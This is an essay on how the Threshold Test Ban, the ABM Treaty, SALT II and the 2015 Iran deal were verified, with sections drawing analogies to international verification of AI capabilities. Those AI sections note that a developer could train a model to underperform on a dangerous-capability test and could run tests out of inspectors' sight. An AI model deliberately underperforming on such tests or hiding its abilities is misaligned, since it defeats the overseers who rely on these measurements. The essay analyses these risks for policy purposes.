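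The drafters had recognized this in 1974. The treaty's protocol required each side to provide geological data and the yields of two calibration tests for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. By delaying ratification, the Senate's doubts also delayed the data that might have reduced them. Another problem was that each government would have reported its own yields, and the other had no way to check them.

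### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure yield on site, using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole parallel to the one that holds the bomb, about ten metres away for a yield near 150 kilotons, and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it from the bottom upwards. Equipment on the surface measures how fast the cable shortens. Analysts can calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the nearby rock, and the temperature of the rock deep below does not affect the result.

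The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons at the Soviet site. That became the new standard for adequate verification, although officials in 1974 had accepted a factor of two. Many people suspected that the government had picked the standard to suit the instrument. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could do equally well once the sites were calibrated, and saw no need to keep foreign technicians at every large test after that. CORRTEX also could not detect a secret test, because the country doing the testing has to admit the technicians and tell them where to drill.

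In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. The Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size near Semipalatinsk for the stations to record. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed that each country measure a nuclear test at the other's site with both CORRTEX and seismology. The two governments agreed to this exchange, which they called the Joint Verification Experiment, at their Washington summit that December.

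The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to Discover's *Testing nuclear weapons is more important than ever*, seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room while the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory worried that the bomb, named Kearsarge, might fizzle. A White House statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988) said the United States hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept the routine use of CORRTEX. The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

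Getting the cable into Soviet ground was a large operation. The American rig proposed for the hole weighed about 50 tonnes and could drill more than 1,800 metres deep, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. Espionage was still a worry too. Both delegations included intelligence agents, and the Soviet visitors caused tension among the Nevada workers, according to the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004).

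Seismologists also used the Soviet explosion to test formulas they had worked out beforehand. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined surface and body waves and got 113 kilotons, well within the limit. By the formulas in the first table above, an explosion of that size at Shagan River should have a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude without correction would have estimated roughly 475 kilotons.

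The experiment cleared the way for a new protocol and for ratification. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, sixteen years after the two leaders signed it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the new rules provided for both seismic monitoring and the on-site method for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The United States thus got the cable measurements it had wanted. The rules were little used, however, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990.

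### What a joint calibration of AI tests would require

The American formula went wrong because analysts applied the value of $a$ from the Nevada test site to the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A test of dangerous capability could go wrong in the same way. Suppose American researchers develop a biology test on American models and find that those scoring above 70% can give a novice serious help. A Chinese model trained largely on Chinese text might score 60% on the English questions and be just as helpful. A state that relied on the score would underestimate the model's danger, and repeating the test would not reveal the error.

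To calibrate the test, the two governments would need models whose real capability they both accept, and so a way to measure that capability, as the cable in the ground measured explosions. One candidate is a supervised trial in which volunteers with little training attempt a harmless laboratory procedure, some with the model's help and some without. Such a trial is slow and expensive, but both sides could watch it. Each could then run its own cheaper test on the same model and see what score corresponds to the help the volunteers got. They would need at least two models to determine the two unknown constants, and more if the relationship is not a straight line. Each country would also have to supply some of the models, as each supplied an explosion in 1988. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects from the US–China dialogue would fall well short of this if the two sides never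 test a model in common.

Secrets would be harder to protect in AI tests than they were in Nevada. The Reagan administration maintained that CORRTEX could measure a bomb's yield without revealing other sensitive facts about its design. Foreign experts who can query a model freely may learn a great deal about how its developer trained it. The article in War on the Rocks argues that monitoring of large computing clusters should be "filterable", so that evidence of compliance is technically separate from all other information and the inspected party can check what has left the site. It concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. The jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose might suit the tests, if engineers can build one that both governments trust.

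The parties would learn less from even a well-run AI calibration than from the one in 1988. An explosion has a single yield, which every sound instrument measures, whereas a model has many capabilities, and the parties could infer little about cyber attack from a calibration for virology. A model's score also depends on how well the testers elicit its capabilities. AI is easier to calibrate in one respect, because both sides can test the same model as often as they like, while a bomb explodes only once.

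Cheating is also easier with AI. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged this impractical above 10 kilotons because nobody could secretly dig a big enough cavity. No comparable physical limit prevents a developer from training a capable model to do badly on a test.

The rock under Semipalatinsk does not change over decades, so a calibration in 1988 could also improve estimates of tests from ten years earlier. AI developers can change their methods within months, so a relationship that held for last year's models may fail for this year's. Computing power has the same weakness as a proxy, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount. The parties would have to repeat the calibration on new models, probably every year or so, and each round would require both governments to open some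 of their best systems to the other.

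## Defences limited by performance: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It restricted the missiles and radars that could shoot down an incoming nuclear warhead. Each government feared that if the other could defend its whole territory, it would have to build many more missiles of its own to get through, so the treaty allowed only small local defences. Some of its limits were numerical, but it also restricted what other kinds of weapons could do. Each side judged this by observing how the other's weapons performed in tests.

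The treaty originally allowed each country to defend two areas, its capital and one field of intercontinental missiles. The areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart, which was meant to stop them from growing into a regional defence, according to the history that the Federation of American Scientists publishes with the treaty's text. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 km and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The treaty also banned mobile land-based defences and any based at sea, in the air or in space.

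Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and sensors, without on-site inspections. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. This suited fixed launchers, which satellites can photograph. According to the US Congressional Research Service (1982), an agreement on offensive missiles from the same talks limited launchers, not missiles or warheads, partly because of what the two sides could monitor.

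### Testing "in an ABM mode"

Both countries also had anti-aircraft missiles, which the treaty did not limit. With a faster rocket and a better radar, such a missile might be able to hit a warhead, and a country could then build a nationwide defence and call it air defence. To prevent this, Article VI forbade the parties to give other missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or to test them "in an ABM mode".

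The ban on capabilities was the real aim, but satellite images cannot show whether an anti-aircraft missile could hit a warhead. The ban on tests covered something each side could observe. Strategic missiles reach speeds of at least 7 km/s, far faster than any aircraft, and engineers would hardly trust an interceptor that had never been tested against such a target. A test means launching a target on a long, high path and firing the interceptor at it. Foreign radars can track both, and foreign receivers can pick up the *telemetry*, the data that a missile radios to the ground during a test. A country that has run no such tests probably has no defence it could rely on in a war.

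The treaty did not define an ABM mode. In April 1972 the American delegation gave its own examples, which appear in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). They included:

- flying an interceptor against a target that follows the path of a strategic missile
- flying it to an altitude where air defences would have nothing to hit
- using a radar to measure such a target as it re-enters the atmosphere

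The two governments agreed on a common definition in 1978 but kept it secret. The Congressional Research Service's 2000 report *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* also describes a threshold that the United States used internally. If a test involved a target faster than 2 km/s or an interception above 40 km, officials checked it against the 1978 definition. Crossing the threshold did not by itself count as a violation.

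Rules about tests also depend on knowing what to look for. The treaty described a missile defence by the parts it had in 1972: interceptors, launchers and radars. If someone invented a system based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, the parties promised only to discuss limits on it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, which hoped to put lasers in space, argued that the treaty therefore allowed it to develop and test them. Critics replied that the ban on space-based defences covered every technology.

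### Radars that had to face outward

The treaty was strictest about large radars because a defence needs them to find warheads and guide interceptors, and because they take years to build. A country could stockpile interceptors in secret, but it would struggle to build a national network of large radars quickly.

Each side still needed radars to warn of an attack. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country and facing outward, and a photograph can show whether a radar meets both conditions. Radars placed this way could detect incoming missiles, but they were badly placed to guide a defence of the interior and easy for foreign missiles to destroy.

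For other large *phased-array* radars, which steer their beams electronically, the parties limited the product of average power and antenna area:

$$P \times A \le 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ watt-square-metres}$$

A radar with an average power of 30 kilowatts and an antenna area of 100 square metres is exactly at the treaty's limit of 3 million watt-square metres. This product of power and area is a good proxy for a radar's performance because power determines how much energy the radar sends out and area determines how much of the echo it collects. For a radar that scans the same part of the sky in the same time, range grows with the fourth root of the product, so doubling the range requires a product 16 times as large. Each side can measure the other's antennas by satellite and use receivers to estimate a radar's power once it is switched on.

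The limit did not apply to permitted missile defences, test ranges or early-warning radars on the periphery. The parties also exempted radars for tracking objects in space and for verifying treaties. These two exemptions depended on a radar's purpose, which is much harder to identify from photographs than its antenna.

### Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite spotted an unfinished radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The ten-storey building had been under construction for several years, but cloud and long winter nights had delayed its discovery. It stood about 750 km from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory. Its location and orientation were wrong for an early-warning radar.

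The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal. Nobody could check this from the radar's signals, because it was unfinished and had never operated. But the direction it faced was evidence of its purpose. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued that it was not very useful for tracking satellites and ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. American officials feared a third use, guiding interceptors to protect the missile bases nearby. One of them complained that the Soviet Union could have built the radar on its periphery at somewhat higher cost, which suggests that it may just have been a cheaper early-warning station. The treaty banned it either way, so American analysts did not have to prove that it was part of a missile defence.

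At least one Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, agreed in private. He wrote in a December 1986 note, published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inland. In public, his government spent three more years trying to avoid admitting this. It let American visitors tour the site in 1987 and stopped construction that October. It then offered to dismantle the radar if Washington promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and England.

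On 23 October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He implied that the military had misled the country's leaders about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

Six years passed between a photograph of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and the Soviet admission that it violated the treaty, even though the radar was as big as an office block. The Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments raised complaints in private, had a better record with smaller disputes. In the late 1970s, the American government said that every Soviet activity it had questioned there had either stopped or been acceptably explained. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, countered that the previous administration had settled disputes by accepting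 violations. The radar did little military harm, because it never worked and would have been of little use without a large force of interceptors, but the long argument over it made the American government wary of further treaties.

### The line drawn in 1997

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and allied forces in Saudi Arabia. The United States wanted better defences against such missiles, and the treaty allowed these defences as long as they could not stop strategic missiles. However, the treaty did not define the boundary between the two kinds of missile. The shortest-range missile that the United States and the Soviet Union had treated as strategic in 1972, a Soviet submarine missile, could fly 1,400 km. By the 1990s China had a land-based missile with a range of 3,500 km, and a defence against it might also have some chance of stopping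 a Russian strategic missile.

The American negotiators proposed to count an interceptor as an ABM weapon only if tests had *demonstrated* that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km/s. Russia objected that an interceptor might be able to stop Russian missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. It wanted to limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 km/s, because a faster interceptor can reach more distant targets and defend a larger area. That limit would have ruled out the US Navy's plans for a wide-area defence.

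After almost four years they reached a compromise, which they signed in September 1997 together with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement Relating to the Treaty* (1997) covers slower interceptors. It deems them to comply with Article VI if, in tests:

- the interceptor never exceeds 3 km/s
- the target never exceeds 5 km/s
- the target's range is no more than 3,500 km

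The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement Relating to the Treaty* (1997) covers faster interceptors. It sets the same limits on targets and bans interceptors in space, but it contains no provision that a system meeting these conditions complies with the treaty. Two hypothetical interceptors show the difference.

| | Interceptor A | Interceptor B |
|---|---|---|
| Based on | Land | A ship |
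| Its highest speed in tests | 2.6 km/s | 4.4 km/s |
| Target's highest speed | 4.1 km/s | 4.1 km/s |
| Target's range | 2,000 km | 2,000 km |
| Result | Allowed | Its owner decides whether it complies |

Interceptor A passes all three tests, so its owner doesn't need to consult the secret definition of 1978. Interceptor B was tested against the same target but flies too fast for automatic approval. Its owner has to judge whether it could counter strategic missiles or has flown in an ABM mode. The other parties can ask questions in the commission but have no veto. A single test against a target moving at 6 km/s would end A's automatic approval, while the same test of B would break the agreement.

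The US Army's THAAD interceptor, which flew at about 2.8 km/s, was slow enough to be clearly allowed. The Navy's planned system, at just under 4.5 km/s, was not, but the United States decided for itself that the system complied. Some Russian observers thought the duty to consult meant both countries had to agree. In Congress, critics feared American engineers would make their interceptors worse to avoid the dispute.

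The speed limit for automatic approval was also less strict than it looks, because it applied to an interceptor's "maximum demonstrated" speed, according to the State Department's *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997). A missile that could reach 3.5 km/s but had never exceeded 2.9 km/s in a test would have passed. To make such evasion harder, the five countries agreed to exchange technical data on certain systems each year and to announce tests against ballistic targets in advance.

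These agreements never took effect. President Bill Clinton said he would send them to the Senate once the Russian parliament had approved START II, a treaty to reduce strategic nuclear weapons. It did so only in April 2000. By then his administration wanted further changes to the ABM Treaty, and many Republican senators wanted to end it. Clinton left office without submitting the agreements.

The treaty did not last much longer. Article I banned a defence of the whole country, which many American politicians by then wanted, citing missiles that North Korea and others might build. A clearer dividing line could not have settled this disagreement. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

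### One test counts for every missile

The two countries also used tests to count warheads. By the 1970s both had missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs). SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, set a limit of 1,200 launchers for these missiles. But satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Many people thought that once such missiles were in service, only an inspector who looked inside could count the warheads, though Potter (1977) reports this argument with some scepticism.

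SALT II avoided the problem with a counting rule. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the country had also tested the type with a single warhead. A similar rule covered launchers. In *SALT MIRV Verification*, Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Soviet negotiators accepted most of this but wanted an exception for two missile fields in Ukraine. The treaty that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979 counted every launcher at both fields.

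The rule overcounts on purpose. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but never deployed it with more than three. For new types of missile, the 1991 START treaty made the penalty for such tests explicit by counting every missile as carrying the most warheads its type had ever carried in a test. A country that tested a new missile once with eight warheads and then deployed 100 of them with three each would have 300 warheads but be counted as having 800, so it had a good reason not to run the test.

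SALT II counted any plane of a heavy-bomber type as a bomber unless visible differences showed it could not do a bomber's job, which put the burden of proof on the owner. The Soviet Union therefore had to modify 31 tanker aircraft. Where two similar systems had no visible difference, the treaty could ban one of them. It banned the Soviet SS-16 missile because it shared so many parts with the permitted, shorter-range SS-20 that analysts would have struggled to tell their deployments apart.

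All of these rules relied on each side being able to see the other's tests. SALT II therefore prohibited encrypting telemetry when that would impede verification. The country doing the testing had to decide whether encryption would impede it, and the Soviet Union continued to encrypt signals. American analysts sometimes could not tell whether a missile was a banned new type or a permitted modification of an old one. The US Senate never ratified SALT II. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, but Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations.

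### Tests that nobody outside can see

A similar rule for AI might forbid developers to test a model in a "cyber-attack mode", or treat every copy of a model as dangerous once one copy has passed a test of a dangerous capability. Such rules made sense for missiles because nobody can develop a reliable missile without flying it in the open, usually many times. SALT II used a new missile's 25th launch as a reference point for fixing its final dimensions. An AI developer does not need to test in the open. To find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, it can build a copy of the network inside its own data centre and run the attack there a thousand times, which looks like any other computing from a satellite.

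Even a reliable report that nobody has run a test would prove less for AI than it did for missiles. A general is unlikely to rely on an interceptor to defend a city if it has never hit a fast target, but someone using an AI model to attack a network can often fail and try again with little loss. A model may also have an ability that its developer neither intended nor looked for. Russia's objection to "demonstrated" capability is therefore stronger for AI than for interceptors.

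A rule that counts only demonstrated abilities could also do harm. Arms control benefits when a country decides not to test a missile with eight warheads. But developers test AI models partly to find dangers before anyone else does, and a treaty that penalised them for finding one would encourage them not to look. A better approach, suggested by the bomber rule, is to presume that a model above a certain training size is dangerous until its owner shows otherwise. Limits on test scores could still be useful if inspectors ran the tests themselves.

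Counting by type is easier for AI in one respect, since every exact copy of a model's weights has the same abilities. It is harder to decide when a modified model counts as a new type. Under SALT II, a missile was new if, for example, its length or launch weight differed by more than 5% from that of existing missiles. No such percentage would work for a model's weights, because even a slight change to them can add a dangerous skill.

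A treaty could require developers to record their tests and share the records, much as SALT II required readable telemetry when verification depended on it. American radars could still track Soviet missiles when the Soviet Union encrypted its telemetry, but if an AI developer leaves a test out of its records, other countries may have no independent evidence that it took place.

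## Enrichment and software limited by grade: the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, inspectors worked inside Iran's nuclear plants, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had watched each other's missile tests from outside. Iran agreed to keep its nuclear programme within set limits for set periods, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, was responsible for verifying the limits.

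Most of the deal's limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. To enrich uranium, engineers turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules towards the wall. One machine separates very little, so they connect many in a *cascade*, each passing its output to the next. The share of uranium-235 is the uranium's grade. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs generally use about 90%.

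### The limits and their expiry dates

The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, publishes the technical limits as *Annex I* of the deal. Most of them applied from 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect.

| Subject | Limit | Length | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | Up to 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stock | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years | January 2031 |
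| Centrifuges at Natanz, the main plant | 5,060 of the first-generation IR-1 type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Research on better centrifuges | Tests with uranium on four named types only, in small numbers | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Work on the design of a bomb (Section T) | Banned, with some exceptions | No end date | None |

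The research limits had several levels. Iran could run computer simulations of new centrifuges freely, including at universities. To build a prototype of a new type in the first ten years, it needed approval from the Joint Commission, which included all the parties. The limits also loosened in steps. After eight years, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but without rotors, the spinning tubes that do the separating. After ten years, it could make them with rotors.

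### Why 3.67% is more than halfway to a bomb

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). They first give each grade $x$ a value:

$$V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

If a plant turns $F$ kilograms of feed into $P$ kilograms of product and $W$ kilograms of waste, the work is

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

The table applies this to 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235, assuming that the plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711% and that the waste always contains 0.3%.

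| Grade reached | Uranium needed at this grade | Share of the work done | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0% | 193 SWU |
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 64% | 69 SWU |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 18.5 SWU |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% | 4.5 SWU |

Uranium enriched to 3.67% has already lost most of its uranium-238, even though 3.67% is far below 90%. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and at 3.67% only 26 are left. By then the centrifuges have discarded nearly 192 of the original 218 kg. The exact shares vary because a country in a hurry could leave more uranium-235 in the waste, which saves work but uses more uranium.

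*Breakout time* is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its limits, not counting the time to build the bomb. It depends on the grade and size of the state's uranium stock and on the number and quality of its centrifuges, so a limit on only one of these would have achieved little.

The deal's own numbers show how they combine. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90%, which takes about 5,360 SWU from natural uranium. A full stock of 300 kg of the gas already has about 940 SWU of work in it. If each IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year, a common assumption, then 5,060 of them do about 4,550, and the breakout time is

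$$\frac{5{,}360 - 940}{4{,}550} \approx 0.97 \text{ years}$$

With nearly four times the permitted stock, Iran could have used only 3.67% feed, and the same machines would have needed about five months. Starting with 42 kg of uranium at 60%, they would need about ten days. These figures assume that Iran could rearrange its cascades instantly and that no machines broke down.

### Following the uranium and the rotors

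A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so the inspectors tried to account for both from the start of production. Iran would then have had to hide a whole supply chain to run such a plant.

The deal's checks began with uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills produce from mined ore. Iran agreed to let the IAEA monitor for 25 years how much concentrate it produced or bought, and confirm that all of it went to a declared plant for conversion into gas.

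At the enrichment plants, the agency could install instruments that measured the grade continuously. A detector on a pipe picks up gamma rays from the uranium-235 inside, and pressure and temperature sensors show how much gas is there. The instruments would detect a rise above 3.67% without anyone taking a sample. Electronic seals reported their status to inspectors on the site. The agency also visited Natanz and Fordow, and could do so daily on request.

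Iran stored its surplus centrifuges under continuous monitoring, including by camera. It could take one out only to replace a failed machine of the same type, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. This stopped Iran from using repairs as a cover for adding machines.

The deal put the workshops under monitoring for 20 years. Iran had to list every rotor tube and bellows (a flexible joint in some rotors), and inspectors counted and numbered them. Iran also had to declare the machines that shape the tubes. Tubes and bellows are much better to count than finished centrifuges in a hidden hall, because only a few kinds of equipment can make them.

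The annex set a 24-day limit for resolving a request for access to an undeclared site. The IAEA first had to explain its suspicion and ask Iran for clarification. If Iran's answer did not satisfy the IAEA, it could request access in writing, and Iran could offer another way to settle the question. The two sides had 14 days from that request to agree. If they did not, the Joint Commission had 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes out of eight, and Iran had 3 more to carry it out. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had exactly five votes, so Russia, China and Iran could not block them. After the United States left the deal, the other four no longer had enough votes to do this on their own.

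Verifying the deal was fairly cheap. The IAEA's report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost at €10.4 million a year, including the wider access that went with the deal.

### Section T and the ban on simulating a bomb

A state with enough weapons-grade uranium still has to design a device that will explode. Section T, the last section of the annex, barred Iran from four kinds of work that could help with this:

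- designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
- developing or using suitable systems that set off explosives at many points at once
- developing or using suitable high-speed cameras and flash X-ray equipment, which record explosions
- developing or using neutron sources driven by explosives

The Joint Commission could approve the detonation systems and the cameras for non-nuclear purposes, under monitoring, but it could not approve the computer models. By contrast, Iran could simulate centrifuges without approval but needed approval for the hardware. The annex does not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that detonation systems have ordinary users, such as oil exploration laboratories, while a civilian has no obvious need to simulate a nuclear bomb.

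Arms-control agreements rarely restrict software, and the parties soon disagreed about how to verify this restriction. In September 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said "Our tools are limited", according to Business Recorder's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* (2017). Iran had promised in other sections to declare its activities or give access to them, but he could find no such promise in Section T. He also wanted a clearer definition of the technology it covered.

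Russia went further and said the agency had no authority over Section T, because the section never mentions the agency. Western governments and the IAEA disagreed. They could cite a UN Security Council resolution requesting that the agency verify all of Iran's nuclear commitments under the deal. The US ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, replied that "the parties must have a common understanding of its terms" (Iran Watch, *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections*, 2017). She had also said President Trump might not certify Iran's compliance without more vigorous inspections. Iran did not comment publicly on Section T at the time, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL (2017), but the head of its nuclear programme called on the IAEA to resist Washington's "unacceptable demands".

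Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, reported that the agency expected to cover 90 to 95% of its task with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. For the rest, it could use the 24-day procedure at any site, military or civilian. He added that the dispute was about verification rather than compliance, since nobody had credibly accused Iran of doing the banned work.

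The IAEA's technical managers reportedly also wanted a declaration of Iran's past work and equipment, to serve as a baseline, and a list of technical specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc expected any such declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and thought intelligence would be more reliable. He objected that a list of specifications might in effect permit Iran to work just below the thresholds. Any counting rule has this weakness, but without a list, inspectors and their hosts can argue indefinitely about whether a particular camera is "suitable" for developing a bomb.

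Access to buildings would help inspectors less with computer models than with anything else in the section. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on surfaces long after the material is gone, but someone with 24 days' warning needs only minutes to move a simulation program to another computer and erase the original. Even if inspectors found the program, they would have to work out what it was for.

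For *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024) surveyed several hundred recent papers in Iran's scientific journals, examined 157 closely and concluded that Iran was probably violating the ban on modelling. The papers described simulations of materials and reactions that matter in a nuclear weapon, but their stated purposes were civilian or conventional military ones. The researchers regard these purposes as cover stories of a kind that Iran's earlier weapons programme had used.

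They may be right, but readers of a journal cannot tell an honest explanation from a cover story. The survey's 157 papers were also chosen for their relevance to weapons, so the number alone cannot show that Iran does an unusual amount of this work. A comparison with papers from a country that nobody suspects would strengthen the case. Inspectors can use the survey to decide which laboratories to ask about, but it cannot replace those inquiries.

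### From near-daily inspections to one power plant

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. The IAEA continued to verify Iran's commitments as agreed for another year. From May 2019 Iran dropped the commitments step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether. In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal.

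Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants under Iran's older safeguards agreement, a type of agreement that all non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must have, so they could report in detail as Iran exceeded the deal's limits. By May 2025, Fordow was producing more than 34 kg of uranium enriched to 60% each month, although the deal allowed no enrichment there. But since February 2021 inspectors had had no access to the centrifuge workshops and had not verified Section T.

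On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. A deal in Cairo that September would have brought them back to all declared sites, but Iran cancelled it in November.

In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", the deal's procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Britain later told the Security Council that the process had finished on 28 September and that six older resolutions were back in force, according to a United Nations transcript. These resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, so a graded limit with intensive monitoring became a total ban that the IAEA could not verify.

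The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have returned only to the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In November the agency proposed that inspectors return gradually, and Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

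Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear programme, said on 29 November that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Whether or not Iran's legal argument is sound, other states will have noticed that declaring a site to inspectors makes its location known.

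### What a gap in the records does

Inspectors can measure the grade of uranium from a sample at any time. To know that none is missing, they also need an unbroken record of how much uranium Iran made, used and moved. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of the stock, for 13 June 2025. Iran then had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, nearly 50 times what the deal allowed. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency says it can no longer provide any information on the stock's size, composition or whereabouts.

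Suppose inspectors return and find 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and Iran says that bombs scattered the rest in a collapsed tunnel. The missing 41 kg would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount the agency counts as enough for one bomb. Inspectors might find traces in the rubble, but they would struggle to show that all of the missing uranium was there.

The gap in the centrifuge records is older and probably worse. The IAEA can count the centrifuges it finds, but it has no independent record of how many rotors Iran has made since February 2021. Even if Iran handed over its own production records, inspectors would have little to check them against. The IAEA said in 2025 that it would not be possible to restore this knowledge.

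Each gap makes the other more serious. To turn the missing 41 kg into weapons-grade uranium within three months, Iran would need only about 560 IR-1s, or fewer machines of a better type. A hall big enough for 560 IR-1s is much easier to hide than Natanz.

According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the attacks began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium, though none of this is evidence that it has.

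### Nuclear safeguards as a model for AI

People often propose an "IAEA for AI", and others dismiss the idea because the technologies are so different. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 of the agency's tools. Krawec thinks the IAEA's system works because it compares states' reports with inspectors' findings and with information from other sources, such as news reports or other governments.

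She discusses three of the tools in detail. The easiest to copy is the IAEA's database of public information, which software updates twice a day and analysts check by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking any government or company. Voluntary reports by developers are the next easiest, since companies already publish some information about their models. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre is the hardest, because it needs an international body with the power to demand it.

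These ratings measure how easily someone could adopt each tool. Ranking the three by the strength of the evidence they provide would probably reverse the order. In 2026 the IAEA could still buy satellite images and read the news about Iran. The images showed vehicles at the tunnels in Isfahan that had held highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA could not tell what the vehicles were carrying.

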